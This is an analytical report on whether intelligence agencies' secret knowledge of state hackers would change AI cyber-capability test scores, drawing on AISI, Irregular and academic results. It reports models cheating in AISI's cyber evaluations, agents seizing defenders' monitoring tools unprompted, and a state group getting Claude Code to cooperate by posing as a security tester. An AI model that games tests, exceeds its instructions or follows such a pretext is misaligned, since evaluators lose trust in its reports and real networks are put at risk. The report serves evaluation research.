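In May 2023, US and allied agencies, working with companies, published a first advisory about Volt Typhoon, a group that the US government attributes to the Chinese state. Over the next nine months, CISA (the US agency responsible for protecting civilian networks and infrastructure), the NSA and the FBI concluded that the original activity was part of a much broader campaign against communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The agencies followed up in February 2024 with CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024).

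The second advisory attributes its assessment to the agencies' incident response work, meaning investigations at organisations the group had broken into. The agencies did not say whether they also used intercepted messages or sources in China. They learned from the victims' networks that the intruders had kept access to some of them for at least five years.

The intruders were unusually restrained. They studied a victim's staff and normal working patterns before breaking in, and in some cases may have avoided using stolen passwords outside office hours so as not to set off alarms. The imaginary intruder who opened the accountancy firm's tax records on weekday mornings did almost the same thing. They mostly used tools already on the victims' machines. After obtaining legitimate accounts, they did little except look around and occasionally steal the passwords again to make sure they still worked.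 In one case they probably took the main password database from three servers over four years.

The agencies inferred the intruders' purpose from this pattern. Spies normally take information, but these intruders showed little interest in it and kept trying to reach the systems that control physical equipment. In one confirmed case they had reached a control system and could have moved to a second. The agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt American infrastructure in a crisis. This is an inference from behaviour, and an intercepted order would be better evidence. But a single victim could hardly have made the same inference, because a water company that found an intruder doing almost nothing might reasonably have thought he had lost interest.

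As with Snake, the agencies could match the techniques to entries in ATT&CK. Test builders learned more from publication about the victims and the pace of the operation than about its techniques. Some victims were smaller organisations with limited security that served larger organisations or important locations. A range designer who had read only about espionage would have had little reason to include a small water utility, or to count five quiet years as a success.

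The case also makes the agencies look less knowledgeable than the other cases do. The CISA advisory says they had only recently found signs of the five-year footholds, so for most of that time they apparently knew no more about them than the victims did. Companies also helped with the first advisory, and the second draws on industry reports that agreed with the agencies' own observations. The agencies' main advantage here was that they could combine evidence from many victims, though a large security firm with the right customers might have done much the same.

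### How long a secret flaw lasts

These cases came to light through accidents and official decisions, so they can't show how long knowledge of hacking usually stays secret. But there are figures for zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a US research institute, obtained data on more than 200 zero-days and their exploits from a private group that finds flaws and writes exploits. The data cover 2002 to 2016.

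The flaws stayed out of public view for an average of 6.9 years after the group found them. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart also estimated that other people independently find about 5.7% of the flaws in a typical stockpile each year.

So an agency with a collection like this one could expect most of it to remain secret for years. But the data came from one group, and the flaws it held may have been harder to find than most. The figures also cover only flaws and exploits, which are one part of tradecraft. Anyone with a copy of a program can search it for flaws, but outsiders can learn an intruder's working habits only if he uses them on someone who notices. Habits could therefore stay secret for longer than flaws, or for less time because the intruder risks revealing them whenever he works,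 and RAND's study doesn't show which.

The figures for flaws may already be out of date, because the data end in 2016, long before AI models could search for flaws with much success. Models like Anthropic's Mythos, which found flaws during the government exercise that The Next Web reported, should find some of the flaws that agencies are holding and help software makers fix more flaws. If outsiders found 6% of a stockpile each year, about three quarters of it would still be secret after five years, compared with only about a sixth if they found 30% a year.

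The rate may not have risen that much. Large programs contain so many flaws that a model may find thousands and still miss most of those in a particular stockpile. The number of flaws that AI finds is therefore weak evidence about how long secret ones last. Someone who holds a stockpile could provide better evidence by repeating RAND's count with data from 2026, but would have good reasons not to publish the result. Secretly held flaws probably now have shorter lives than RAND found, but it is unclear how much shorter.

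### What the agencies miss

In December 2020 the US security firm FireEye, while investigating the theft of its own hacking tools, found that intruders had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network-management software. SolarWinds had unknowingly been sending out these updates since March, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. The intruders chose far fewer of these customers for closer attention, including nine US federal agencies. In April 2021 the US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, which it identified as the group known as Cozy Bear.

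The Dutch had once watched members of this group at work, but a few years later the group spent months inside American government networks before a private company discovered it. A government that understood the intrusion would probably not have left its own departments exposed for so long, though some agency may have had a clue and kept it secret. An agency can lose access to an attacker's computers at any time, and what it learned in 2015 may describe people and methods that have since changed.

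The agencies failed partly because the intruders used servers inside the United States, which were outside the NSA's foreign remit. General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, told the Senate in March 2021 that adversaries were exploiting this gap. FireEye didn't face this limit because the intruders were in its own network.

National priorities also shape what agencies collect. The Territorial Dispute team began with Chinese and Russian hackers and added other countries over time, so its list partly reflects what the US government worried about each year. An agency must answer questions from ministries and generals, much as a security firm must serve its customers, so a country that nobody in Washington is asking about may get little attention.

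Guerrero-Saade and Raiu also argue that even the most capable agency will rarely build expensive new tools to spy on one group of hackers. It is more likely to look for a suitable exploit it already has, a stolen password or an ally with access, and may drop an interesting target if it finds none. If they are right, agencies learn most about attackers who protect their own servers badly. The Snake case is consistent with this, since the FSB's mistakes gave investigators their way in. Secret files may therefore overrepresent intruders whom other spies can easily hack, much as published reports overrepresent those whom victims catch. A group that evades its victims and also secures its own servers could be nearly absent from both records.

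Intelligence about another country's hackers can also be wrong. An agency may attribute an attack to the owner of the server it came from when somebody else has taken over that server. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu describe how Kaspersky found a backdoor, apparently left by another intruder, on a server belonging to a group called NetTraveler. Attackers also steal one another's tools. If one service obtains another's source code and uses it in its own malware, an analyst who identifies groups by their code may mistake the two for one group.

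Private researchers have mistaken two hacking groups for one. DarkHotel and ScarCruft had both broken into the same website and used it in their attacks, and the overlap persuaded Kaspersky and others that they were a single group. The researchers later separated them by looking more closely at their methods and victims. An agency with a camera in the hackers' building would be much less likely to make this mistake, but few intelligence files can be that good. Many must rest on the same kinds of evidence that misled Kaspersky, and fewer outsiders can point out errors in them.

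A test builder with access to secret files therefore gets a different sample of attackers, with its own gaps. The files will help most with things that victims and security firms can't easily see, such as how many people an operation needs, which targets the attackers pass over and when a skilled intruder decides to leave. Judging by the Snake and Volt Typhoon advisories, the files are less likely to reveal anything new about techniques used inside a victim's network.

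## When would secret knowledge change an AI model's score?

An agency's files would probably add few techniques to a test, but they could change how much weight each technique gets. Volt Typhoon mostly used tools already on its victims' machines, so a test builder who had known this early might have given those tools more weight and custom malware less. The new weights would change a model's score only if the model were better with one than the other. The formula and examples below make this more precise. They are this report's own, and the numbers for the accountancy firm are invented.

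### Changing the weights

Suppose a test of the firm covers four techniques. Each technique t has a weight wₜ, which is its share of the total, so the weights add up to 1. The model's success rate on it is sₜ, a number between 0 and 1. The model's score is the weighted average, found by multiplying each success rate by its weight and adding up the results:

S = Σ wₜ sₜ

An agency then reveals that real intruders mostly get into accountancy firms through contractors and rarely use fake invoices. The testers replace the old weights with new ones, w′ₜ. The model is the same, so its success rates don't change.

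| Technique | Public weight | Revised weight | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a password with a fake invoice | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Moving from a laptop to the file server | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Copying the tax records out unnoticed | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Getting in through the printer contractor | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

With the public weights the score is 0.36 + 0.24 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.72. With the revised weights it is 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.48.

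There is a limit to how far new weights can move a score:

change in S ≤ ½ Σ |w′ₜ − wₜ| × (largest s − smallest s)

Both sets of weights add up to 1, so if some techniques gain weight, others must lose the same amount. Here the top two rows lose 0.3 and 0.1, and the bottom two gain 0.1 and 0.3, so 0.4 of the weight moves. The sizes of the four changes add up to 0.8, which counts that weight twice, once as a loss and once as a gain, so the formula multiplies by ½. Moving weight from one technique to another changes the score by that weight times the difference between the model's success rates on the two techniques. That difference is at most 0.7, the gap between the model's best and worst rates, so the score can't change by more than 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.

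The actual fall is 0.24, because we can treat only 0.3 of the weight as moving from the best technique to the worst. The other 0.1 moves between techniques with rates of 0.8 and 0.5. The limit is a standard result in probability theory, and *Deep Inventory Management* (2022) includes a short proof of a more general version.

If a model's success rates all lie between 0.95 and 1, the same revision can move its score by at most 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. Even if the public weights were completely wrong, the score could move by only 0.05. A change of 0.02 would also be hard to distinguish from luck if the testers tried each technique twenty times, because the score would have a standard error of about 0.02. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), which uses the same weighted formula, warns against ranking two models by their scores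 without allowing for this variation.

If testers publish a model's success rate for each technique, an outsider can calculate the most that a secret weighting of the techniques could change its score. If the gap between the highest and lowest rates is small, secret knowledge of how often attackers use these techniques can't change the score much.

The weights in real tests are often easy to improve. According to *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025), benchmark designers who use weights typically choose them arbitrarily. Tests without explicit weights are still weighted implicitly, because a test with twice as many challenges on malware as on stealth counts malware twice as much. Rodriguez and colleagues were more careful than most, since they based their weights on frequency.

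Their results also show how much a model's success can vary by type of challenge. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, solved 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection and attribution, 30% on malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting software flaws. Overall it solved 11 of 50, or 22%. Moving a fifth of the total weight from exploiting flaws to avoiding detection would have raised this score to almost 29%. So if an agency had revealed that state hackers depend more on stealth than the public record suggests, the model would have looked more dangerous. But each category had few challenges. The 11% could be one success in nine, and a second success would have doubled it.

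Newer benchmarks in other fields give some idea of how much weights affect rankings. *Dual Exam* (2026), a test of AI agents, compared a score that counts every item equally with one that counts four subject areas equally. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first either way, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash moved from sixth to second. *HandWorldBench* (2026), which tests models that simulate hands, tried 88,913 sets of weights, and no model moved more than three places. It kept the weight of each of its six categories between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share, so the HandWorldBench results may understate the effect of a discovery that changes the weights drastically.

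### Steps that must all succeed

A weighted average lets a model make up for failing at one thing by doing well at another, but an intruder often can't do this. If he steals the password and finds the file server but sets off the alarm, he may not get any files.

Suppose an intrusion has five steps, and the model has an independent 90% chance of succeeding at each. Its chance of completing all five is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. An agency then reveals that alarms in real offices detect something the replica's alarm misses. The testers rebuild that step, and the model now gets past the alarm only 30% of the time. Its chance of completing the intrusion falls to about 0.20. If the testers had averaged the five success rates instead, the score would have fallen only from 0.90 to 0.78.

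Here the agency tells the testers which step they built wrongly, but they still have to get the figure of 0.3 themselves by measuring how the model does on the corrected step. An agency might instead know that real intruders skip the 0.3 step because they never touch the machine with the alarm. Removing that step would raise the result from 0.20 to 0.66.

Researchers already use chains like this to estimate risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks from ATT&CK's tactics and assumed that an attacker must succeed at every step. They asked experts how much AI would raise each probability. To save effort, they skipped steps at which attackers already succeed at least 85% of the time. That is reasonable for measuring how much AI helps, since raising 85% to 100% multiplies the overall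 chance by less than 1.2. But it would be a poor way to look for mistakes in the estimates, because the highest estimates can be too high by the largest amount.

For attacks by states, Murray and colleagues used broad steps, such as getting into a network, because the methods are "often unknown or highly varied". An intelligence agency could help fill in unknown methods, but if methods vary a lot, knowing a few of them exactly may not improve the estimate.

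MITRE's APT29 plan shows more concretely which step a secret would have to concern. In *Introducing SOLVE+*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, rated how difficult each of the ten steps in the plan's first scenario would be for a human, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 10. Moving to a second machine was hardest, at 3.4, while collecting data there scored only 0.8. Irregular combines the step scores with a formula that gives the hardest steps far more weight, then adds an amount for planning. This brought the whole scenario to 5.4, in the medium band.

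Under that formula, adding 3.6 points to the difficulty of the move between machines would raise the scenario's rating to about 7.9, in the hard band, while adding the same amount to the data collection would raise it only to about 6.0. Irregular found that stealth added almost nothing to the difficulty of the move, although MITRE describes APT29 as distinguished by its stealth. If an agency knows how the real group avoids notice during this step, a more faithful version of it could change the rating a lot. However, the ratings describe difficulty for people, and different steps may be hard for a model.

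### Scores near a threshold

A change in the score matters only if it changes what somebody does. If testers rate a model dangerous at 0.5 or above, the fall from 0.72 to 0.48 means they no longer rate it dangerous, but with a threshold of 0.3 they would rate it dangerous at either score.

To bring the score from 0.72 down to a threshold of 0.5, a drop of 0.22, the testers would have to move at least 31% of the weight, because the gap between the model's best and worst rates is 0.7. An agency that thinks the public weights are roughly right could conclude that the rating is safe from this kind of revision. If the threshold were 0.70 instead, moving 3% of the weight could be enough. A government that wants to know where its secrets matter most could therefore start with uneven models whose scores are close to its threshold.

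Revising the weights can make the test less accurate. Suppose the true weights for attacks on accountancy firms are 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The model's score should then be 0.65. The public weights gave 0.72, which is 0.07 too high, and the revised weights gave 0.48, which is 0.17 too low. The agency was right that contractors matter more than the public record suggests, but it overestimated how much more.

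Secret weights could easily overstate attacks on contractors if an agency mostly sees intruders who guard their own servers badly, and those intruders happen to favor contractors as targets. Secret weights reliably improve a test only if they are closer to the truth than the public ones. Even then, they reduce the largest possible error but not necessarily the error in a particular case, where the mistakes in the public weights might have cancelled out.

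The true weights are also uncertain when the attacker is an AI, because a model that chooses its own route may use each technique more or less often than state hackers do.

**A technique missing from the test.** If an agency knows of a technique that the testers never included, the model has no measured success rate on it, and changing the weights can't produce one. If the technique deserves a weight of 0.3, the testers shrink the four public weights in proportion to make room. The measured techniques then contribute 0.7 × 0.72, or 0.50, and the unmeasured one contributes between 0 and 0.3, so the true score is between 0.50 and 0.80. To narrow that range, someone has to build a test of the technique and run the model on it.

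Some gaps of this kind are publicly known. Murray and colleagues had no suitable benchmark for social engineering (tricking people into giving an intruder access), so they had to extrapolate from tests of other skills. If an agency had advised them to give social engineering more weight, their estimates would have depended even more on that extrapolation.

### Dependence and choice

The figure of 0.59 for the five-step chain assumes that the model's failures are unrelated. The model would complete the chain in 90% of runs if the failures all occurred in the same runs, but in only 50% if no two occurred in the same run. After the correction to the alarm, it can't succeed in more than 30% of runs, because every complete intrusion has to get past the alarm. So the correction lowers the result however the failures are related, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

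Testing steps separately can also miss failures that arise only when a model has to combine the steps. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that do well on individual tasks but can't put them in sequence or recover from their own errors. Outside hacking, *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports on 16 models that faced several kinds of difficulty at once, such as software faults and misleading instructions. In these runs, 18.9% of the failures did not appear in any matching run with a single difficulty.

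Murray and colleagues account for dependence between steps by asking experts for the chance of success at each step given success at the one before. Multiplying these chances gives the right overall chance of success, but a tester who wants to measure them needs enough runs that reach each step.

It isn't clear how reliability changes over a long task, either. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that existing results fitted well with a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human. He later concluded that the chance of failure probably falls as a task goes on, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026). The paper argues that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if the chance of failure stayed constant within each task, and recommends repeated runs of the same task instead.

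The weighted average also assumes that the attacker uses techniques in fixed proportions. Murray and colleagues distinguish attacks in which the intruder can try several techniques from those in which he gets only one attempt. At the accountancy firm, the model succeeds with a fake invoice 90% of the time and through the printer contractor 20% of the time. It gets in 92% of the time if it can try both and the results are unrelated, and 90% of the time if it gets one attempt and picks the easier way.

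In that case, learning that state hackers prefer contractors would lower the weighted score but hardly change what the model could do to the firm. Learning that most firms now block fake invoices, or that the builders overlooked a third way in, would matter much more. But the model also has to identify the easier way in. If it gets one attempt and tries the contractor's connection, it will get in only one time in five.

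## Do AI models attack along the routes that state hackers use?

If an AI model can find its own way into a network, a test that has it follow a state group's past attacks may measure the wrong thing. AISI has tested models on one cyber range where experts planned the attack in advance and on another where they tried to leave no way in.

### The Last Ones

AISI compares models using The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from scouting it to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. In April 2026, according to AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

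OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon followed, finishing two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives a later figure of three in ten for GPT-5.5 and six in ten for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer Mythos may not be much better than the old one at this task, because two models with the same true success rate of 45% would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time if each made ten attempts. But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in three of ten attempts.

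AISI calls the network in The Last Ones small and weakly defended, and its builders put the attack path there deliberately. Finishing the test therefore shows that a model can find and follow an intrusion route designed by an expert, but not which route it would take on a network where nobody had prepared one.

### Zero Energy

AISI built its hardest range, Zero Energy, to find out whether AI models attack along the routes that state hackers use. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the network as "threat-modelled", meaning that the designers worked out what attacks to expect and chose defences to match. SpecterOps, a US security company, helped with the work, which took five months according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

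The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its offices, administrators and researchers each have a separate login system. Administrators use a dedicated machine for their most powerful accounts. The computers sign or encrypt their internal traffic, and automated software protects the computers. AISI started each model on a machine that could reach the network but had no login for it. The goal was to take control of the research computers by obtaining the stored, scrambled form of the chief administrator's password. AISI gave the models no guidance on how to do this.

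The NCSC helped to review the security architecture. Its reviewers found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, a Spanish-language report that takes this detail from another outlet's summary. If that is right, reviewers at an agency with access to secret files on state hackers missed a route that the models later found. This is some evidence that secret knowledge of past intruders doesn't let a reviewer predict what a model will do. The evidence isn't strong, because the NCSC reviewed a design, while the models attacked a finished network with a mistake that wasn't in the design.

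| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The five hours reported in some headlines refers to this run. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

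GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all twelve of AISI's runs. This is strong evidence that it can take over this network, although a model with a true success rate of 78% would also succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty. It is much weaker evidence about other networks, because every run used the same network and one overlooked weakness there could account for all twelve successes.

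The models' methods are better evidence about the routes they take. AISI, quoted by Help Net Security, described models that formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The models also combined what they learned on different machines and drew on knowledge of cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

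### How much the range's faults matter

The mistake was in the finished network's router, which let the models make connections that appeared to come from inside the company. They could therefore reach protected internal servers without first breaking into the machines that face outwards. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI called this a position of "assumed compromise", though the models still had no logins. Zero Energy didn't show whether the models could get past the company's outer defences.

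However, the fault alone was not enough to get them to the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, apparently had the same advantage and still failed every time. Real networks also contain mistakes that their owners have missed, and intruders are free to exploit them.

When a test doesn't prescribe a route, it is harder to tell whether a model succeeded by hacking well or by exploiting a flaw in the simulation. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers who accept any route have to read the logs and decide whether the model's route would exist outside the simulation.

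Several other conditions made the attack easier. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly inside the simulation. The machines lacked security fixes from September 2026 onwards. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. This is reasonable in a test of ability, but a customer could not expect the same performance from the public versions.

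Some conditions probably made the attack harder. The models had no internet access and no human to advise them. The network had no careless staff and none of the forgotten old equipment that lets intruders into many companies. It also had none of the cloud services that most organisations now rely on, though it is hard to say whether these would have helped or hindered the models. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

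AISI described its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair as a statement about ability, because a model could do better with more computing time, better software around it or a skilled human partner. But its score could fall on a corrected version of the range. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and test models from both outside and inside it.

Most importantly, the tests lack a security team, human or AI, to investigate an alarm or shut the intruder out. Haigh said the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

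### What this does to the case for copying past attackers

In light of Zero Energy, counting how many of the APT29 plan's twenty steps a model completes seems like a poor way to measure how dangerous the model is. Adding secret steps would make the plan match APT29's methods more closely, but a model that found another route would still score low.

But AISI's result doesn't show that models usually attack in ways that states don't. Zero Energy's designers tried to block the familiar routes, so the models had to look for unfamiliar ones. On an ordinary network, a model trained on thousands of public accounts of intrusions may well start with the methods they describe, because those methods often work.

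Recent incidents fit that expectation. The NCSC has seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. The attackers repurposed software built for legitimate security testing and combined it with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. They used common tools to exploit known flaws, but their attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper than before. These are only the incidents that victims noticed and reported, so attackers with more unusual methods may be missing.

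Models and state hackers therefore probably overlap most on weak targets, where both can use whatever is easiest. Volt Typhoon's intruders didn't need new techniques to stay in American networks for years. The overlap probably shrinks on stronger targets, so a list of a state group's habits is less useful there for predicting what a model will try.

### Staying hidden

Irregular, the company that rated the difficulty of the APT29 plan, worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on separate skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in 100% of its attempts both at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws, but in only 52% of its attempts to evade detection. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94%, 85% and 51%, so the newer model improved on the first two skills but hardly at all on evading detection.

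This set of tests has 22 challenges across the three skills. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once, and both unsolved challenges must involve evasion, since it never failed at the other two skills. With so few challenges, the 52% could depend heavily on which alarms Irregular chose to include. Still, the 48-point gap between skills matters for the score formula in the last section. If an agency's knowledge led testers to move a fifth of a test's weight from network attacks to evasion, the model's score would fall by almost ten points. Moving weight between network attacks and finding flaws would not change the score.

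Irregular also ran GPT-6 Astra against real, current software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several zero-days. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. AISI uses "hardened" more loosely to describe its Zero Energy network, which had strong controls but also a faulty router, missing fixes and one important protection switched off.

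An agency's files could help builders add a realistic security team to a range, even if the model chooses its own route. Suppose an agency knows that a state group has had access to accountancy firms' networks for years by logging in only during office hours, and that no firm's security team has ever noticed. If the simulated team catches every such login, it is more alert than real teams, and the test will make models look less dangerous than they are. The builder can make the team less alert without asking any model to imitate the group.

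As in the Volt Typhoon case, government investigators could also learn this from break-ins at many victims, with no spying on foreign hackers.

### Agents told to act like states

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, June 2026) tested imitation of state hackers directly, with defenders present. The researchers told AI agents to behave like five state groups: APT28 and APT44, which belong to Russian military intelligence; APT29; APT41, from China; and Lazarus, from North Korea. They wrote each agent's instructions from the group's page in ATT&CK, so the agents had only public knowledge. All the attacking agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

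Each imitated group attacked two ranges. One represented a technology company with about twenty machines, some of which still had preset passwords. The other represented a hospital operator and a government agency with about fifteen machines, in a network divided into closely guarded sections. The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model. With five groups, there were 20 runs, one for each combination of group, range and defender. The defender had 30 minutes to prepare, and then both sides worked for about five and a half hours.

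Balassone and colleagues report that the attacker won all ten runs on the company range, taking over between two and twelve machines, and none of the ten on the divided range. They define a win as control of the whole network's login system or of at least three machines, but they did not apply this definition consistently. When the attacker imitated APT44 on the company range against Opus 4.6, it took over only two firewalls, and they recorded a win. In a run on the divided range, the attacker also took over two machines, after the defender's session had ended, and they recorded a successful defence. By their definition, the attacker won nine of the ten runs on the company range and none on the divided range. That difference is still very large, and the choice of group to imitate had a much smaller effect.

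The researchers credit the layout of the network. But the two ranges also differed in how many easy passwords they had, and the researchers found that a defender's most useful step was changing the preset passwords in advance. With only two ranges, it is hard to say how much each difference mattered.

The imitations of different groups looked alike at the start. Every run began by scanning the network, looking for services and guessing passwords. Later the imitations diverged somewhat, favouring different ways of stealing and reusing passwords. But in eight of the ten runs on the company range, the attacker also took over the defenders' monitoring tool and used it to issue commands, which none of the instructions had suggested.

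On the company range, between 55% and 80% of the techniques the agent used in each imitation appear in ATT&CK's entry for the real group. The researchers argue from this that an investigator could plausibly mistake an imitation for the real group, but they also write that the agents' behaviour bears little resemblance to that of the groups they were imitating. Both statements can be partly true, because the percentages don't measure how much of a group's known behaviour the agent reproduced. If a group's entry lists fifty techniques and the agent uses ten, eight of them from the list, then 80% of the agent's techniques match the entry, but the agent has reproduced only 16% of the techniques listed there.

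Even the 80% score may be weak evidence of imitation, because state groups share so many techniques that an agent with no group to imitate might have scored nearly as high. A stronger test would compare each agent's behaviour with the other four groups' entries as well, and would repeat each combination several times to measure how much runs vary under the same instructions. Balassone and colleagues do report early results from different agent software, in which two of the five imitations again matched their groups about as well.

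The agents were worst at the habits that make state hackers hard to find. Across all five imitations they used no custom malware, didn't encrypt their communications with the machines they controlled and didn't cover their tracks, although ATT&CK, which is public, documents such behaviour for several of these groups. The public descriptions may have been too general to act on, in which case an agency's more detailed knowledge might have helped. Another possible explanation is that Opus 4.6 wasn't good enough at hiding, so secret instructions would have made little difference. Irregular found that evasion barely improved between two later OpenAI models, which gives some support to the second explanation.

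An attacker that hid badly could still succeed. In the run with the fastest detection, the defender noticed the intruder after about eight minutes, and the attacker still took over every machine. Haigh said of Zero Energy that attacks of this kind would be detectable, but that detection helps only if the defenders respond in time. A saboteur or an extortionist can sometimes win by being fast, but a spy who wants to read a ministry's email for five years has to stay hidden, so knowledge of how states do this matters most in tests of long-term espionage. A range that runs for six hours, or even 42, can test only the beginning of such an operation.

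Seven of the paper's eleven authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software and the alias2-mini model. Another works for CYBER RANGES, which supplied both ranges, but the paper declares no competing interests. This conflict matters most for the claim that alias2-mini achieved the same strategic results as Opus 4.6, since on the company range alias2-mini lost an average of 9.8 machines per run and Opus 4.6 lost 4.6. The claims about imitation promote Alias Robotics' products less, but they too rest on a single attacking model and mainly on the firm's software.

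### A state group with ordinary tools

The clearest public case of state hackers handing an operation to an AI model is the GTG-1002 campaign, which Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic detected it in September 2025 and described it that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They succeeded in a few cases. To get the model to cooperate, they pretended to work for a security firm testing its clients' defences.

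The group mostly used freely available security-testing tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, and wrote its own code mainly to connect them to the model. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each operation. People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to attacking, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. Someone also had to check the model's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery.

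The 80% to 90% figure is a share of the work, which is a poor measure of how much the people mattered. Deciding which organisation to attack and when to go further takes up a tiny part of an operation, but the intruders' experience counts most in these decisions. An agency watching the hackers might also see them making these decisions, which a victim would not.

GTG-1002 suggests that a test with public tools can come close to how at least one state group used AI. It is weaker evidence about the tradecraft that states value most. A Chinese group that types its best secret methods into an American company's product reveals them to that company, so it has strong reason to use ordinary methods there. If it ran a model on its own computers, it could use any method without an AI company watching. Anthropic is also the only source for most of these details, and its evidence comes from its own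 service.

### What a model can achieve, and whom it helps

A test builder might want to know what a model can achieve, and OpenAI defines its top danger level in hacking in roughly those terms. According to OpenAI's *path to astra*, a model reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal, or if it can find and exploit serious flaws in many hardened real systems without human help. Zero Energy comes close to directly testing the first condition, without copying any one group's techniques.

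An intelligence agency might instead ask how much more a particular state's hackers could do with the model than they can already do without it. AISI did not measure how much the models it tested could help a human attacker. No test of the model alone can measure this, because the answer also depends on what the hackers can already do.

Two invented groups show how much the answers can differ. To steal files, each must move through the victim's network and then stay hidden long enough to copy them. Suppose a model always succeeds at moving through the network and stays hidden half the time, roughly as GPT-6 Astra did in Irregular's tests, and that success at one is unrelated to success at the other.

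| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Moves through the network | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Stays hidden | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Succeeds without the model | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Succeeds if the model does the moving | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Working alone, the model succeeds half the time, regardless of which state is interested in it. It doubles Group A's success rate but raises Group B's by only five percentage points, because Group B was already good at what the model does well. The calculation assumes that Group A can stay hidden while the model moves through the network, which might be false if the model's activity is easy to detect.

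The model could also help Group B attack more victims at once, which the table doesn't show. If the group's ten skilled people can handle only twenty victims at a time, a model that does most of the work might let them handle two hundred, with the same success rate for each. Whether that matters depends on how many people the group has and how many targets it wants.

Outsiders can measure the model's two success rates on a public range, but they would have much more trouble filling in the rows about the hackers. Published reports rarely cover failed attempts, and even a complete count would show only that both groups succeed 45% of the time. An agency that had watched the operators at work might know that one group is stealthy but short of technical skill and that the other is the reverse. It would still need to know which operators it had watched, since the FSB's users of Snake varied so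 much in ability.

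## How do governments bring secret knowledge into AI testing?

An analyst who knows how a state's hackers work can improve an AI test by building it, reviewing somebody else's design or helping decide which scores count as dangerous. In the United States, two presidents have ordered classified testing of AI models' hacking skills and given the NSA a leading role. In Britain, AISI does the testing, with help from the NCSC.

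### The 2024 memorandum

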